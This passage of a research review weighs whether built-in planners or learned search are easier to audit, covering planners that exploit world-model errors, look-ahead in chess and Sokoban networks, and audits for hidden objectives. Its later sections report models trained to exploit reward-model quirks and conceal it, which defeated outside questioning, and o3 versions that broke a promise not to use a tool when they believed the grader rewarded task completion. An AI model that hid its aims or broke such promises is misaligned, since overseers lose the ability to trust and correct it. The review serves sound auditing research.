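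Hu and colleagues also reversed the sign of the faulty step, which raised accuracy on one set of images from 76.9% to 81.5% in the network that follows the derivation. The version that Yu and colleagues trained reached 86.7%, but it replaces one of the derived matrices with free weights, so the derivation no longer applies to it. An auditor who wants to know whether a layer lowers its objective has to measure the objective before and after the layer, because the derivation only explains what the designers intended.

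### Longer searches and worse plans

Byrnes and Turner expected a strong search to find its evaluator's mistakes. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether this happens in published latent planners. Their clearest case is again DINO-WM on Wall. The planner used the cross-entropy method, with 300 candidate plans in each round. After every round, Tian and colleagues ran the planner's current plan in the simulator from the original starting position.

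Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Within the first 30 rounds, the planner found a working plan for 122 of the problems, but its plan after round 30 failed on 64 of these. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare a problem's earlier working plan with the later failing one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost and was therefore better by the written objective, so the solver was working correctly.

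They ran the same test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method. Some used MPPI, a method that averages its candidate plans and gives the cheaper ones more weight. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved:

| World model and task | Search method | Solved at some round | Lost by the final plan | Final success | Final success with the round-trip check |
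|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 (68%) | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | cross-entropy | 122 | 64 (52%) | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, moving a jointed arm | cross-entropy | 137 | 64 (47%) | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 (32%) | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, moving a cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 (17%) | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, moving a cube | cross-entropy | 152 | 25 (16%) | 64% | 79% |
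| JEPA-WM, Wall | cross-entropy | 104 | 15 (14%) | 71% | 75% |

The other six combinations lost at most 8%, and DINO-WM lost nothing in Push-T or in a maze. So the critics were right that a planner's search can exploit errors in its model, but this doesn't happen in every case. An auditor with a simulator can check for it by executing the plan after every round on about 50 problems.

Telling failing plans from working ones is much harder without a simulator. Tian and colleagues tested several scores by measuring how often each rated a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one, where guessing would give 50%. The predicted cost was right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% in the cube task. The distance between the predicted final state and the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing. The best of several other scores based on the prediction reached 56% and 63%.

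A planner's search selects plans whose predicted ending looks like the goal, whether or not they would reach it. This weakens one of the main arguments for planners, that each action comes with a reason an auditor can check. When a plan fails in this way, an auditor reading the log would see, for example, a route through a door to the goal, just as they would for a plan that works.

### A fault in the data

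On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the problem to the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the pictures, but the stored position labels record a movement of only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action changes the agent's position, so the search chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal because those data contained the same fault.

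Correcting the labels and training the model further raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 82% and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. The same extra training on the faulty labels hardly helped. The model in the earlier trolley example also predicted half the true movement, but training had adjusted the cost to compensate. Here the cost was a fixed formula, so nothing compensated for the error.

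Even a low average error would not have been reassuring. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes a model with noise in a variable that indicates which of two goals is active. The agent succeeded in 197 of 240 attempts and ended in a hazard in 35. In the examples shown, the noise had led it to the wrong goal. The total prediction error did not predict which attempts would go wrong. Auditors therefore need to know which quantities a decision depends on and test the model on those.

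### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues also repaired many of the affected planners without correcting the data. They trained a small network to take two successive states and estimate the actions that lead from one to the other. During planning, they apply this network to the predicted states and penalize the plan if the estimated actions differ from the planned ones. For example, if the planned actions add up to 10 but the estimated actions add up to 6, the penalty is proportional to (10 − 6)² = 16.

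The network estimates only the sum of each block of five actions, because many blocks lead to the same state. Moving 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 ends in the same place as 3, 0, 0, 1, 1. In a two-room task, the network estimated the sum almost perfectly but predicted the individual actions no better than their average would.

This *round-trip check* raised DINO-WM's success on Wall after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, while planning took only 0.2% longer. Stopping the original search at its best round would have given 56%. The check works because it changes how the planner ranks plans. At round 20, without the check, only 44% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs, compared with 80% with it.

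The check has limits. After 60 rounds, success on Wall had fallen to 65%. When the agent can replan, the check barely raises success there (89% instead of 88%), because the published setup stops each search after 10 rounds and a second plan corrects many mistakes. In the cube task, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning. It can also lower success where the search was already sound, as it did for JEPA-WM in Push-T (from 67% to 52%).

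The check brings behaviour closer to the goal in the picture, which is what people would expect from reading the original cost. But the planner now minimizes a sum of two terms, and the second comes from another learned network that an auditor has to examine.

### Choosing which plans to compare

A world model may rank some plans well even if a long search would exploit its errors. If it overrates every plan by 5 points, the ranking is still correct. But if it overrates plans more as a robot's movements get larger, a search will keep making the movements larger.

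Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk through a maze. Its planner improves each plan by following the gradient of the predicted cost. Over the first 10 steps of this search, the true error after carrying out the plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it had risen to 23.4, even though the predicted error had kept falling, and the gap between the two had almost doubled.

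They then carried out eight alternative plans from each state, returning the simulator to that state before each plan. When the plans came from long gradient searches, the model picked the best one 12% of the time, as chance would give. When the plans came from recorded movements, it picked the best one 27% of the time. The model and the scoring method were the same in both cases.

CriticJEPA therefore uses a second network to propose plans. This network learns from recorded movements which actions lead from one state to another, and the world model only chooses among its proposals. Success in the maze rose from 68% to 79%, with about an eightieth of the computation. Five short gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal, raised success to 89%. But behaviour now depends heavily on the proposals. If the second network never proposes a certain route, the planner won't take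 it, however low its cost, and an auditor who reads only the cost function can't know this.

MuZero's learned policy protects it in a similar way. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained agents on three simple games and compared the model's predicted rewards for sequences of actions with the actual rewards. The errors grew as play became less like the play that had produced the training data. MuZero's search favours moves to which its policy assigns high probability, so it mostly stays where the model is accurate.

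So MuZero does not simply choose the line of play that its model scores highest. An auditor who tried to predict its moves by searching the same model without the policy might find lines that score well only because the model is wrong about them. He et al. think this also limits how much planning can improve on the policy. Staying close to familiar play protects the search from the model's errors but makes it harder to discover something better.

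A planner that is itself a learned network also has this problem. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner trained through a frozen world model, and acknowledges that the planner can exploit the world model's errors. Further training of the world model reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it.

### A cost that changes after the audit

AdaJEPA keeps adjusting its encoder as it acts, which changes what its cost measures even though the cost formula stays the same. Suppose an encoder represents a scene by two numbers, an object's position and twice its brightness. One plan leaves the object 2 centimetres from its goal at the right brightness, so its cost is 2² = 4. Another leaves it 1 centimetre away, but in a shadow that changes its brightness by 0.8, so its cost is 1² + (2 × 0.8)² = 3.56 and the planner chooses it. If an update makes the second number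 three times the brightness, the second plan's cost rises to 1² + (3 × 0.8)² = 6.76 and the planner switches to the first.

Wang and colleagues keep these changes small. After each block of actions, AdaJEPA takes a single training step on its five most recent observations. Each new task starts from the original weights, so changes do not build up across tasks. An auditor could examine the original weights, save each update, and later reconstruct the exact cost behind any action. This would explain a decision afterwards, but it wouldn't show in advance what the cost will become.

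Freezing the encoder would keep the distance fixed and let only the predictions change. In tests with unfamiliar object shapes, this worked about as well as changing the encoder too. It worked less well with unfamiliar lighting or maze layouts, because the encoder was part of the problem. In unseen mazes, the full method raised success with gradient-based planning from 53% to 66%, and to 79% when AdaJEPA changed the predictor's first layer instead of its last.

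The designers could therefore choose a cost that stays fixed, but this would sometimes reduce performance. Wang and colleagues instead argue that world models should keep learning in use, and they suggest combining AdaJEPA with continual learning. If updates then carried over from task to task, an auditor could no longer rely on a known starting point.

### What a hard constraint guarantees

If the solver works, a hard constraint on a predicted state guarantees that the *prediction* obeys the rule. To say anything about the real state, one also has to know how wrong the prediction can be. Suppose a robot should stay at least 1 metre from a person, and let d be its real distance and d̂ the predicted one. Then

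$$\hat d \ge 1 + m \quad \text{and} \quad |d - \hat d| \le m \quad \text{imply} \quad d \ge 1.$$

If predictions are never off by more than 0.3 metres, a planner that requires a predicted distance of 1.3 metres will keep the robot far enough away.

The limit on the error has to hold for the plan that the search selects, not just on average over ordinary plans. Suppose 2,000 of a planner's candidate routes are quicker than any safe route but pass too close to the person, and the model correctly rules out 99.9% of such routes. If its errors are independent, it will miss about two of the 2,000 on average, and there is an 86% chance that it misses at least one. In that case the planner will choose a dangerous route, because it is quicker than every safe one.

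A constraint can also depend on a network's current input. In the speed planner that Wong and colleagues tested, a network processes an image of a traffic sign and produces the rule that the solver must follow, such as a target speed of zero for a stop sign. If the network misreads the sign, the solver will follow the wrong rule exactly. The car's maximum acceleration, by contrast, is a fixed number in the program that the network can't change, so the planned acceleration stays within that limit whatever the sign says, provided the solver returns a valid answer.

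Limits of this kind, on quantities the system sets directly, are the easiest to guarantee, but they may not prevent the outcome people worry about. Tian and colleagues tried limiting every action to the range found in the training data. On the Wall task, this reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On the cube task, the share stayed at 16% because most of the actions were already within the range. The failing plans combined ordinary movements into a sequence whose result the model predicted wrongly.

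## Does a built-in search keep the network from learning its own?

The forecast is that a built-in search makes a network less likely to learn its own. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also suggest that a network without a built-in tree search might have to learn something like one internally to play chess well. The forecast would gain support if networks trained with a strong built-in search learned to look ahead less than otherwise identical networks trained without one, and lose support if they learned to look ahead as much or more. Look-ahead in a single network is weak evidence either way, since the same network might have learned more of it without the built-in search.

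### Look-ahead in Leela

The closest evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, whose developers train its networks for use inside Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies how the policy of a 15-layer Leela network with 109 million parameters chooses a move in a single pass, without the tree search.

They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They dropped the ones a smaller Leela network could solve, because these may not require look-ahead, and the ones Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, Leela sacrifices a knight, a pawn takes it, and Leela's rook gives checkmate. The rook move is the third move, counting both players' turns.

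To test whether Leela uses the third move when it chooses the first, the researchers made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing its internal numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. In layer 10, doing this to the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the largest drop from any other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

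One of Leela's 360 attention heads, which pass information between squares, often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set only that connection to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had a much smaller effect. The researchers also trained a simple probe to read the third move's landing square from Leela's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

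Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of the fifth and seventh moves as well, although probes detected the seventh only weakly. Jenner and colleagues had followed a single line of play and had not tested whether Leela compares several. In 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, Cruz disturbed the squares of one line. This often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, even when the disturbed square belonged to the third move. Leela therefore seems to consider at least two continuations. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and the results varied widely with the type of position.

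### Why Leela looks ahead anyway

Leela is an apparent counterexample to the forecast, since its network has learned to look ahead despite having a strong built-in search. However, its training rewards look-ahead directly. As in MuZero, training adjusts the policy to predict how often the search tried each move. Suppose the policy gives a sacrifice a probability of 10%, but the search tries it in 600 of its 800 simulations. The training target is then 75%. To predict this in a single pass, the network has to anticipate some of what the search will find. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a cycle in which better predictions guide the next searches, which in turn improve the predictions. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches run by an earlier model.

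The forecast seems to fit systems trained differently from Leela. Suppose the built-in search can find a checkmate three moves away without the network's help. If the training loss depended only on the move the search finally plays, the network would not be penalized for missing the mate. Leela's network is penalized, because training scores its own prediction, made before the search has helped. In differentiable MPC the loss depends on the planner's output, so such systems are a fairer test of the forecast.

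The need for speed might also discourage learned search. Hubinger and colleagues expected that pressure to save time would favour ready-made heuristics over learned search. A built-in search that calls its network constantly creates this pressure, whether or not it covers everything worth searching for. Ruoss and colleagues note, for example, that Stockfish's evaluation network has a highly specialized design that makes it fast, because the search has to evaluate many positions.

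Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz trained a comparison network without search. The chess networks that learned to predict Stockfish's scores can't serve as that comparison, because they also learned from a search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports signs of internal search in a Sokoban agent without built-in search, but the game and the kind of network are different.

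In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) came closer by training a Leela network further through self-play without search. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on checkmates in four rose from 77% to 81%, while its playing strength stayed about the same or improved slightly. This fits the forecast, because a network that has to play without search gains more from seeing further ahead. But the improvement depended on a training term that kept the network close to its original policy. Without any such term, its probability of producing the full solution to a checkmate in five fell to 0.07 times its earlier value. Both versions also started from a network that had already learned from search, so neither shows what training without search from the start would have produced.

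Even if Leela's look-ahead did count against the forecast, it would not be a rival objective. As far as anyone has shown, it serves the same purpose as the tree search, which is to find winning moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a conflict elsewhere in the network. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the later layers favoured safer moves. When they weakened that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

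On these puzzles, the training search gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target did not cause the preference for safety. The preference is probably a habit that works in ordinary games but fails in puzzles. Although it is not a second search with its own goal, it influences play, and an auditor who read only the tree search's code would not find it.

### Direct and amortized optimization

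Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* contrasts amortized optimization, in which a network learns to predict solutions, with *direct* optimization, which works out a solution for each new situation. In symbols, the direct optimizer computes

$$u^*(x) = \arg\min_u f(x, u)$$

for each situation x. The amortized one has to find parameters θ during training that make its answers g close to stored solutions,

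$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(g_\theta(x_i),\, u^*(x_i)\big),$$

where ℓ measures the difference. Afterwards it simply returns g(x). As in LeCun's "Mode 1", the objective f affects it only through training. If someone changes f after training, the direct optimizer changes its behaviour at once and the amortized one carries on as before.

More computing power lets a direct optimizer find solutions unlike anything it has done before, and brings an amortized optimizer closer to the solutions in its data. Conjecture concludes that the safety of amortized systems depends on the dataset as well as the reward. AlphaGo, like MuZero, combines direct and amortized optimization.

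A network can also learn a search procedure along with its results. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes language models trained on search trees written out as text, up to three levels deep. The trained models write their own trees before choosing a move and no longer need an outside program to run the search. Contrary to the forecast, training on written searches taught these networks to search.

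Conjecture also doubts that a network with a fixed number of layers can run a powerful search in a single pass. A language model that reads its own earlier output is less limited, because it can spread a search over many passes.

### How much MuZero needs its planner

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much of MuZero's performance comes from planning during training and how much from planning when it acts. The eight tasks included Atari games, Sokoban, Go on a small board and simulated robots. MuZero can use search to set the targets for training the policy, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions in the final test. The table shows median scores, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for the full system.

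| Version | Search sets targets | Search acts in training | Search acts in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | one step only | no | no | 46.7 |
| Learn | yes | no | no | 68.5 |
| Data | one step only | yes | no | 66.7 |
| Learn and data | yes | yes | no | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | yes | yes | yes | 100 |

MuZero still scored 90.3 with the planner switched off for the test. The policy had gained most of the benefit of planning during training. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. In both, search during the test was crucial. Schrittwieser and colleagues likewise suggest that a model helps most where precise planning matters.

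Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action and ignores the policy. Performance collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator instead of the learned model. In Sokoban, trying every action and choosing the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy without any search. The value function was apparently unreliable for actions that the policy rarely takes. So the policy protects the search from errors in the learned value function, as well as the world-model errors described earlier.

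### What the planner's log leaves out

These results matter to an auditor who reads only the planner. Suppose a robot uses MuZero's search formula and has learned to take a short route through a kitchen. Its policy gives the short route a probability of 99% and a longer one 1%. The owners then raise the penalty for spills, so the short route scores 0.5 and the longer one would score 0.8. The auditor reads the new penalty and predicts that the robot will take the longer route.

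If an untried action starts with a score of 0, the search first tries the longer route only after about 1,600 simulations. With MuZero's Atari budget of 50 simulations, the robot would keep taking the short route, and the log would contain no score for the longer one. More training under the new cost could correct the policy, but changing the cost alone would not.

Leela shows a milder version of this. With enough search, the full engine found the solutions that its policy had overridden. Sandmann and colleagues found that this took more search with the final layer's policy than with the previous layer's. An auditor therefore needs to test the policy without the planner and check how much search it takes to overturn the policy's first choice. It would also help to know which penalties applied when the policy was trained.

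### Where built-in search is competitive

The recommendation to build in search depends on whether search makes the system worse. It doesn't in chess, where the strongest engines combine a hand-written search with learned evaluations, or in parts of robotics. The racing drone described earlier matched the best systems that have no planner, and V-JEPA 2-AC handled objects more reliably than a model that imitated demonstrations. In both tasks, engineers can list or measure the actions and state the goal as a cost function.

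In 2026, general-purpose networks dominate in language, programming and mathematics. Conjecture explains that direct optimization has trouble outside narrow domains because the number of possible actions becomes very large, chance plays a role, and the system can't observe everything that matters. A programmer's next step can be almost any piece of text, and often nobody can write a formula for how good the result is.

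These networks do learn from a kind of search. Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela's training with that of reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps. A reasoning model's training samples several chains of steps for each problem and makes the ones that reach a correct answer more likely. But Leela's search can correct a poor first guess by following its consequences, whereas sampling finds a good chain only as often as the model already produces one. After training, the model can work without outside search. If Hubinger and colleagues are right about the pressure towards learned search, that pressure remains strong in the systems people use most.

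### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could test the forecast with a set of chess networks with the same architecture and amount of training. The first would play without search and learn only from the results of its games. The second would also play without search but learn to predict the visit counts of a tree search. The others would evaluate positions for a built-in search, and training would grade only the move that this search chose. Each of these would have a different limit on how many positions the search can examine, for instance 10, 100 or 1,000.

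The tests of Jenner and colleagues would show how much each network looks ahead. If the forecast is right, look-ahead should decrease as the built-in search gets larger. If the second network looked ahead more than the first, that would support the view that imitating a search teaches look-ahead. A network can also show little look-ahead because it plays badly, so the networks compared should judge quiet positions equally well.

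Existing work covers parts of this design. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) varies both how an AlphaZero system trains and whether it searches at test time, which separates what is stored in the weights from what the search adds. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that differ in how they used search during training, so probing those for future moves would be an easier way to start.

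To look for a rival objective, the experiment would need two goals that agree throughout training. For example, the networks could train only on games in which the winner also captured more pieces. Researchers would then give the networks positions where the winning line loses material, and check whether the future moves represented inside each network belong to that line or to the one that captures the most pieces.

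## How well can a search that a network learned by itself be read?

People who call a built-in objective easier to audit are usually comparing it with a network in which nobody wrote a search. If auditors could find a search that such a network had learned and read off its target, they would gain little from building one in. If the network contains no search, or no single objective, they may be looking for something that isn't there. Alignment researchers have argued for both possibilities, and experiments with a puzzle-playing network and with language models now provide some evidence.

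### Redirecting a learned search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes "retargeting the search", which means changing the goal of a learned search as well as reading it. The proposal assumes that the network represents concepts people also use, such as "what the user intends", and that it contains a general search process that takes a goal and returns a plan. Researchers with good enough tools would find both and set the concept as the search's goal. A household robot that had been searching for ways to win its owner's praise would then search for ways to do what the owner meant to ask for.

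Wentworth expects such a search partly because people can take on very different goals. Within a couple of years, one colleague had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas. Wentworth infers that something in a person's mind must accept new goals. A search that splits a problem into parts also has to accept each part as a goal. The proposal is therefore to replace only the outermost search's goal and let the system keep setting its own subgoals.

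If this worked, developers would know where to put the goal, as the designers of a built-in optimizer do, but they would still have to decide what it should be. Wentworth accepts this, and doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

Critics in the comments doubted that one can swap the goal and keep everything else. If someone told Stockfish to collect as many pawns as possible, its shortcuts for recognizing a winning move would be of little use, and its tables of solved endgames would have to be recomputed. Wentworth replied that general methods can produce shortcuts for any goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which helps with any start and end points. But another commenter pointed out that a system might consider only ten plans and pick the best, so most of the optimization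 would happen in proposing the ten. A new goal would then change only which of the ten it picks. Built-in search has this weakness too. The kitchen robot's old policy, for example, kept it from trying the longer route.

### Networks that store no objective

The post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* questions whether a trained network would contain a search to redirect. Short programs can be extremely slow. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten different numbers. This weakens a common argument for expecting a search, which is that training favours simple programs and a search is a short program.

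Human programmers like short code because it saves them time. Gradient descent instead adjusts a network's weights to get the best result from a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of sequential steps, perhaps 50. Evaluating candidates that the network then rejects uses computation that could have gone into a better first guess, so the result might be a loose collection of heuristics. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* reaches much the same conclusion using the example of a grandmaster who has one second to move, and adds that there may be no clear point at which a network starts to optimize.

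On this view, "Where is the objective?" is the wrong question for an auditor to ask. The post suggests that this might even be good news, because simple programs can be hard to predict. For example, the rule "halve an even number, triple an odd one and add 1" takes 10 steps to reach 1 from 26, but 111 steps from 27. A search with a one-line objective could surprise its auditors in the same way, while a bundle of heuristics might be harder to describe but behave more predictably. The latent planners that found overrated plans are consistent with this worry, although nobody has compared them with heuristic networks on that point.

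Wentworth replied that search doesn't mean checking candidates one by one. People working on a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "search", which the post reserves for processes that evaluate many candidates. Auditors can set that dispute aside, since they need to know whether the network represents a target somewhere they could read or change it.

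The post also makes an exception for tasks such as random mazes, where there are few regularities to exploit and search adds little overhead. Sokoban, in which every level has a new layout, seems to be such a task. Both sides should therefore expect to find search in Sokoban, so finding it is weaker evidence about language models than it might seem.

### The plan inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before every move. It learned to play through reinforcement learning, without a built-in search or a separate world model.

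In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues guessed that the network stores, for each square of the board, whether a box will leave that square and in which direction. They trained a probe with only 160 parameters to predict up, down, left, right or never from the network's internal numbers for one square. It did far better than a similar probe given only the board, and its predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later actions better.

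The researchers then edited the agent's plan in 200 levels designed so that it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. It normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. With this change in the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% with random patterns of similar size. Making it push a box along a longer route worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1%. This is retargeting on a smaller scale than Wentworth proposes, because it changed the agent's route but not its destination.

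Taufeeque and colleagues found that the probes were unnecessary. The network's internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid that matches the board, and 59 of them represent the plan. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will be pushed to the right. Erasing the values that the 59 plan channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Editing the channels for box movements produced the intended change of action in 86.3% of cases.

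They also worked out how the plan grows. Suppose a box has to travel along a corridor to a target:

1. The first layers mark a square next to the box and a square next to the target.
2. At each update, a fixed set of weights copies a mark to the neighbouring square in the same direction, so one path grows from the box and another from the target until they meet.
3. Weaker weights copy marks around corners, so paths turn mainly when they can't go straight on.
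4. Walls produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets another route grow.
5. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The copying weights are in effect part of a world model, because they encode where each push leads. Understanding how the network searches also helped improve it. The network had trained on 10×10 boards and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15×15, where the marks faded before the paths met. Strengthening the weights that update the internal state by 20% let it solve such levels up to 25×25. The same channels and mechanisms appeared in four other training runs.

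### A plan, but is there an objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and say they found its learned value function. The channels behave somewhat like one. Targets produce positive values, obstacles produce negative ones, and the path with the stronger values is selected.

But the channels don't record the length of a plan, even though training subtracted 0.1 points for every step. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects first. To test this, the researchers started a level with two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path. An auditor who had watched it play normally might have concluded that it minimizes steps, which it didn't do in this test.

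Neither study found a function that takes an outcome and returns how much the network favours it. The closest thing to an aim of getting boxes onto targets is the set of weights that start paths at targets. Those weights respond to the colours of the squares, so a non-target square coloured like a target would presumably start a path too. The network also has an output that estimates future reward, and an auditor can query it for any board. But a separate output chooses the moves, so a high estimate doesn't by itself make the network do anything.

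Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the network's 96 channels. They also don't know what makes the network switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Finding an objective that someone planted

Language models are far larger, and nobody has a comparable account of how one plans. Auditors can still try to identify a model's objective. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in which one group planted an objective in a model and other groups looked for it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the design with an open model, and they describe the original game in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

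The planted objective was to get high scores from a *reward model*, a network that scores answers during training, by exploiting its mistakes. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about some fifty quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with unnecessary decimal places or with film recommendations at the end. They then trained it to exploit all but five of these quirks, and finally to hide that it was doing so. In the reproduction, the model also exploited the five quirks it had encountered only in the documents, which is good evidence that it had learned something more general than a list of trained habits.

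Four teams audited the original model without knowing its hidden objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several identified the objective and the specific quirks, using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and the training data. The team without access to the training data failed. Documents in that data described the quirks in plain language, so the success is limited evidence that audits would find an objective that arises by itself during reinforcement learning, which would leave no such description.

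In the reproduction, questioning the model from outside failed almost completely after it had learned to conceal its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into a long list of features, few of them active at once. One feature was active both on the documents about quirks and where the model exploited one, whether by giving a country's population in brackets or by urging people to vote. But it also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They say they don't know whether it would have helped an auditing team.

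In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They gave each of 56 versions of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI agent investigate. An audit counted as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a helper model write many text openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read the model's internal state helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that used only outputs.

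Success also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent found 86.6% of the behaviours learned from documents when the model had received only the milder concealment training. For behaviours learned from examples, the gains were modest, and they mostly disappeared under stronger concealment training. A more capable investigator might do better, but even in these tests the agent knew that there was something to find.

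### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Without a planted objective, the auditor needs a way to choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour. One important case involves the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. A model whose objective is to do what its developers intend acts the same as one whose objective is a high score whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

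Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards some behaviour f and the developers want the opposite. In the other set, the roles are reversed. The measure is the difference

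$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where R is how often a copy shows the behaviour, G stands for what the grader rewards and D for what the developers want. The conflict between the two is essential. A model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and use them to please the users. The researchers also avoided simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models can recognize this as a test. One reasoned that it should side with the users because that was what graders would reward.

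Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A shorter report by the same group, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a similar pattern in a test about falsifying reports for a regulator.

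To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. An auditor can therefore use it to learn something about what a model is aiming for without locating an objective in the weights.

The auditor has to think of the candidate aims first, though, because comparing the grader with the developers can't reveal a third aim. As the researchers define it, the measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, such as not being modified. These two models would behave very differently once nobody was grading them. And the results apply only to the kinds of task tested, mostly programming.

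### Readable neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that most single neurons are understandable. It estimates that about 90% have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Interpretability researchers had long believed that single neurons were a poor place to look for meaning, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

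Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support this by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output rather than at what activates it. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that comparing a model's neurons before and after further training helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

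This is progress towards readable parts, but a network's goal depends on how those parts work together. Researchers can say what most channels in the Sokoban network mean, but no channel encodes its usual preference for short paths. That preference results from which path connects first. Similarly, researchers can know that a neuron adds "John" without knowing whether the model is answering a question about the Bible or helping someone break into a computer.

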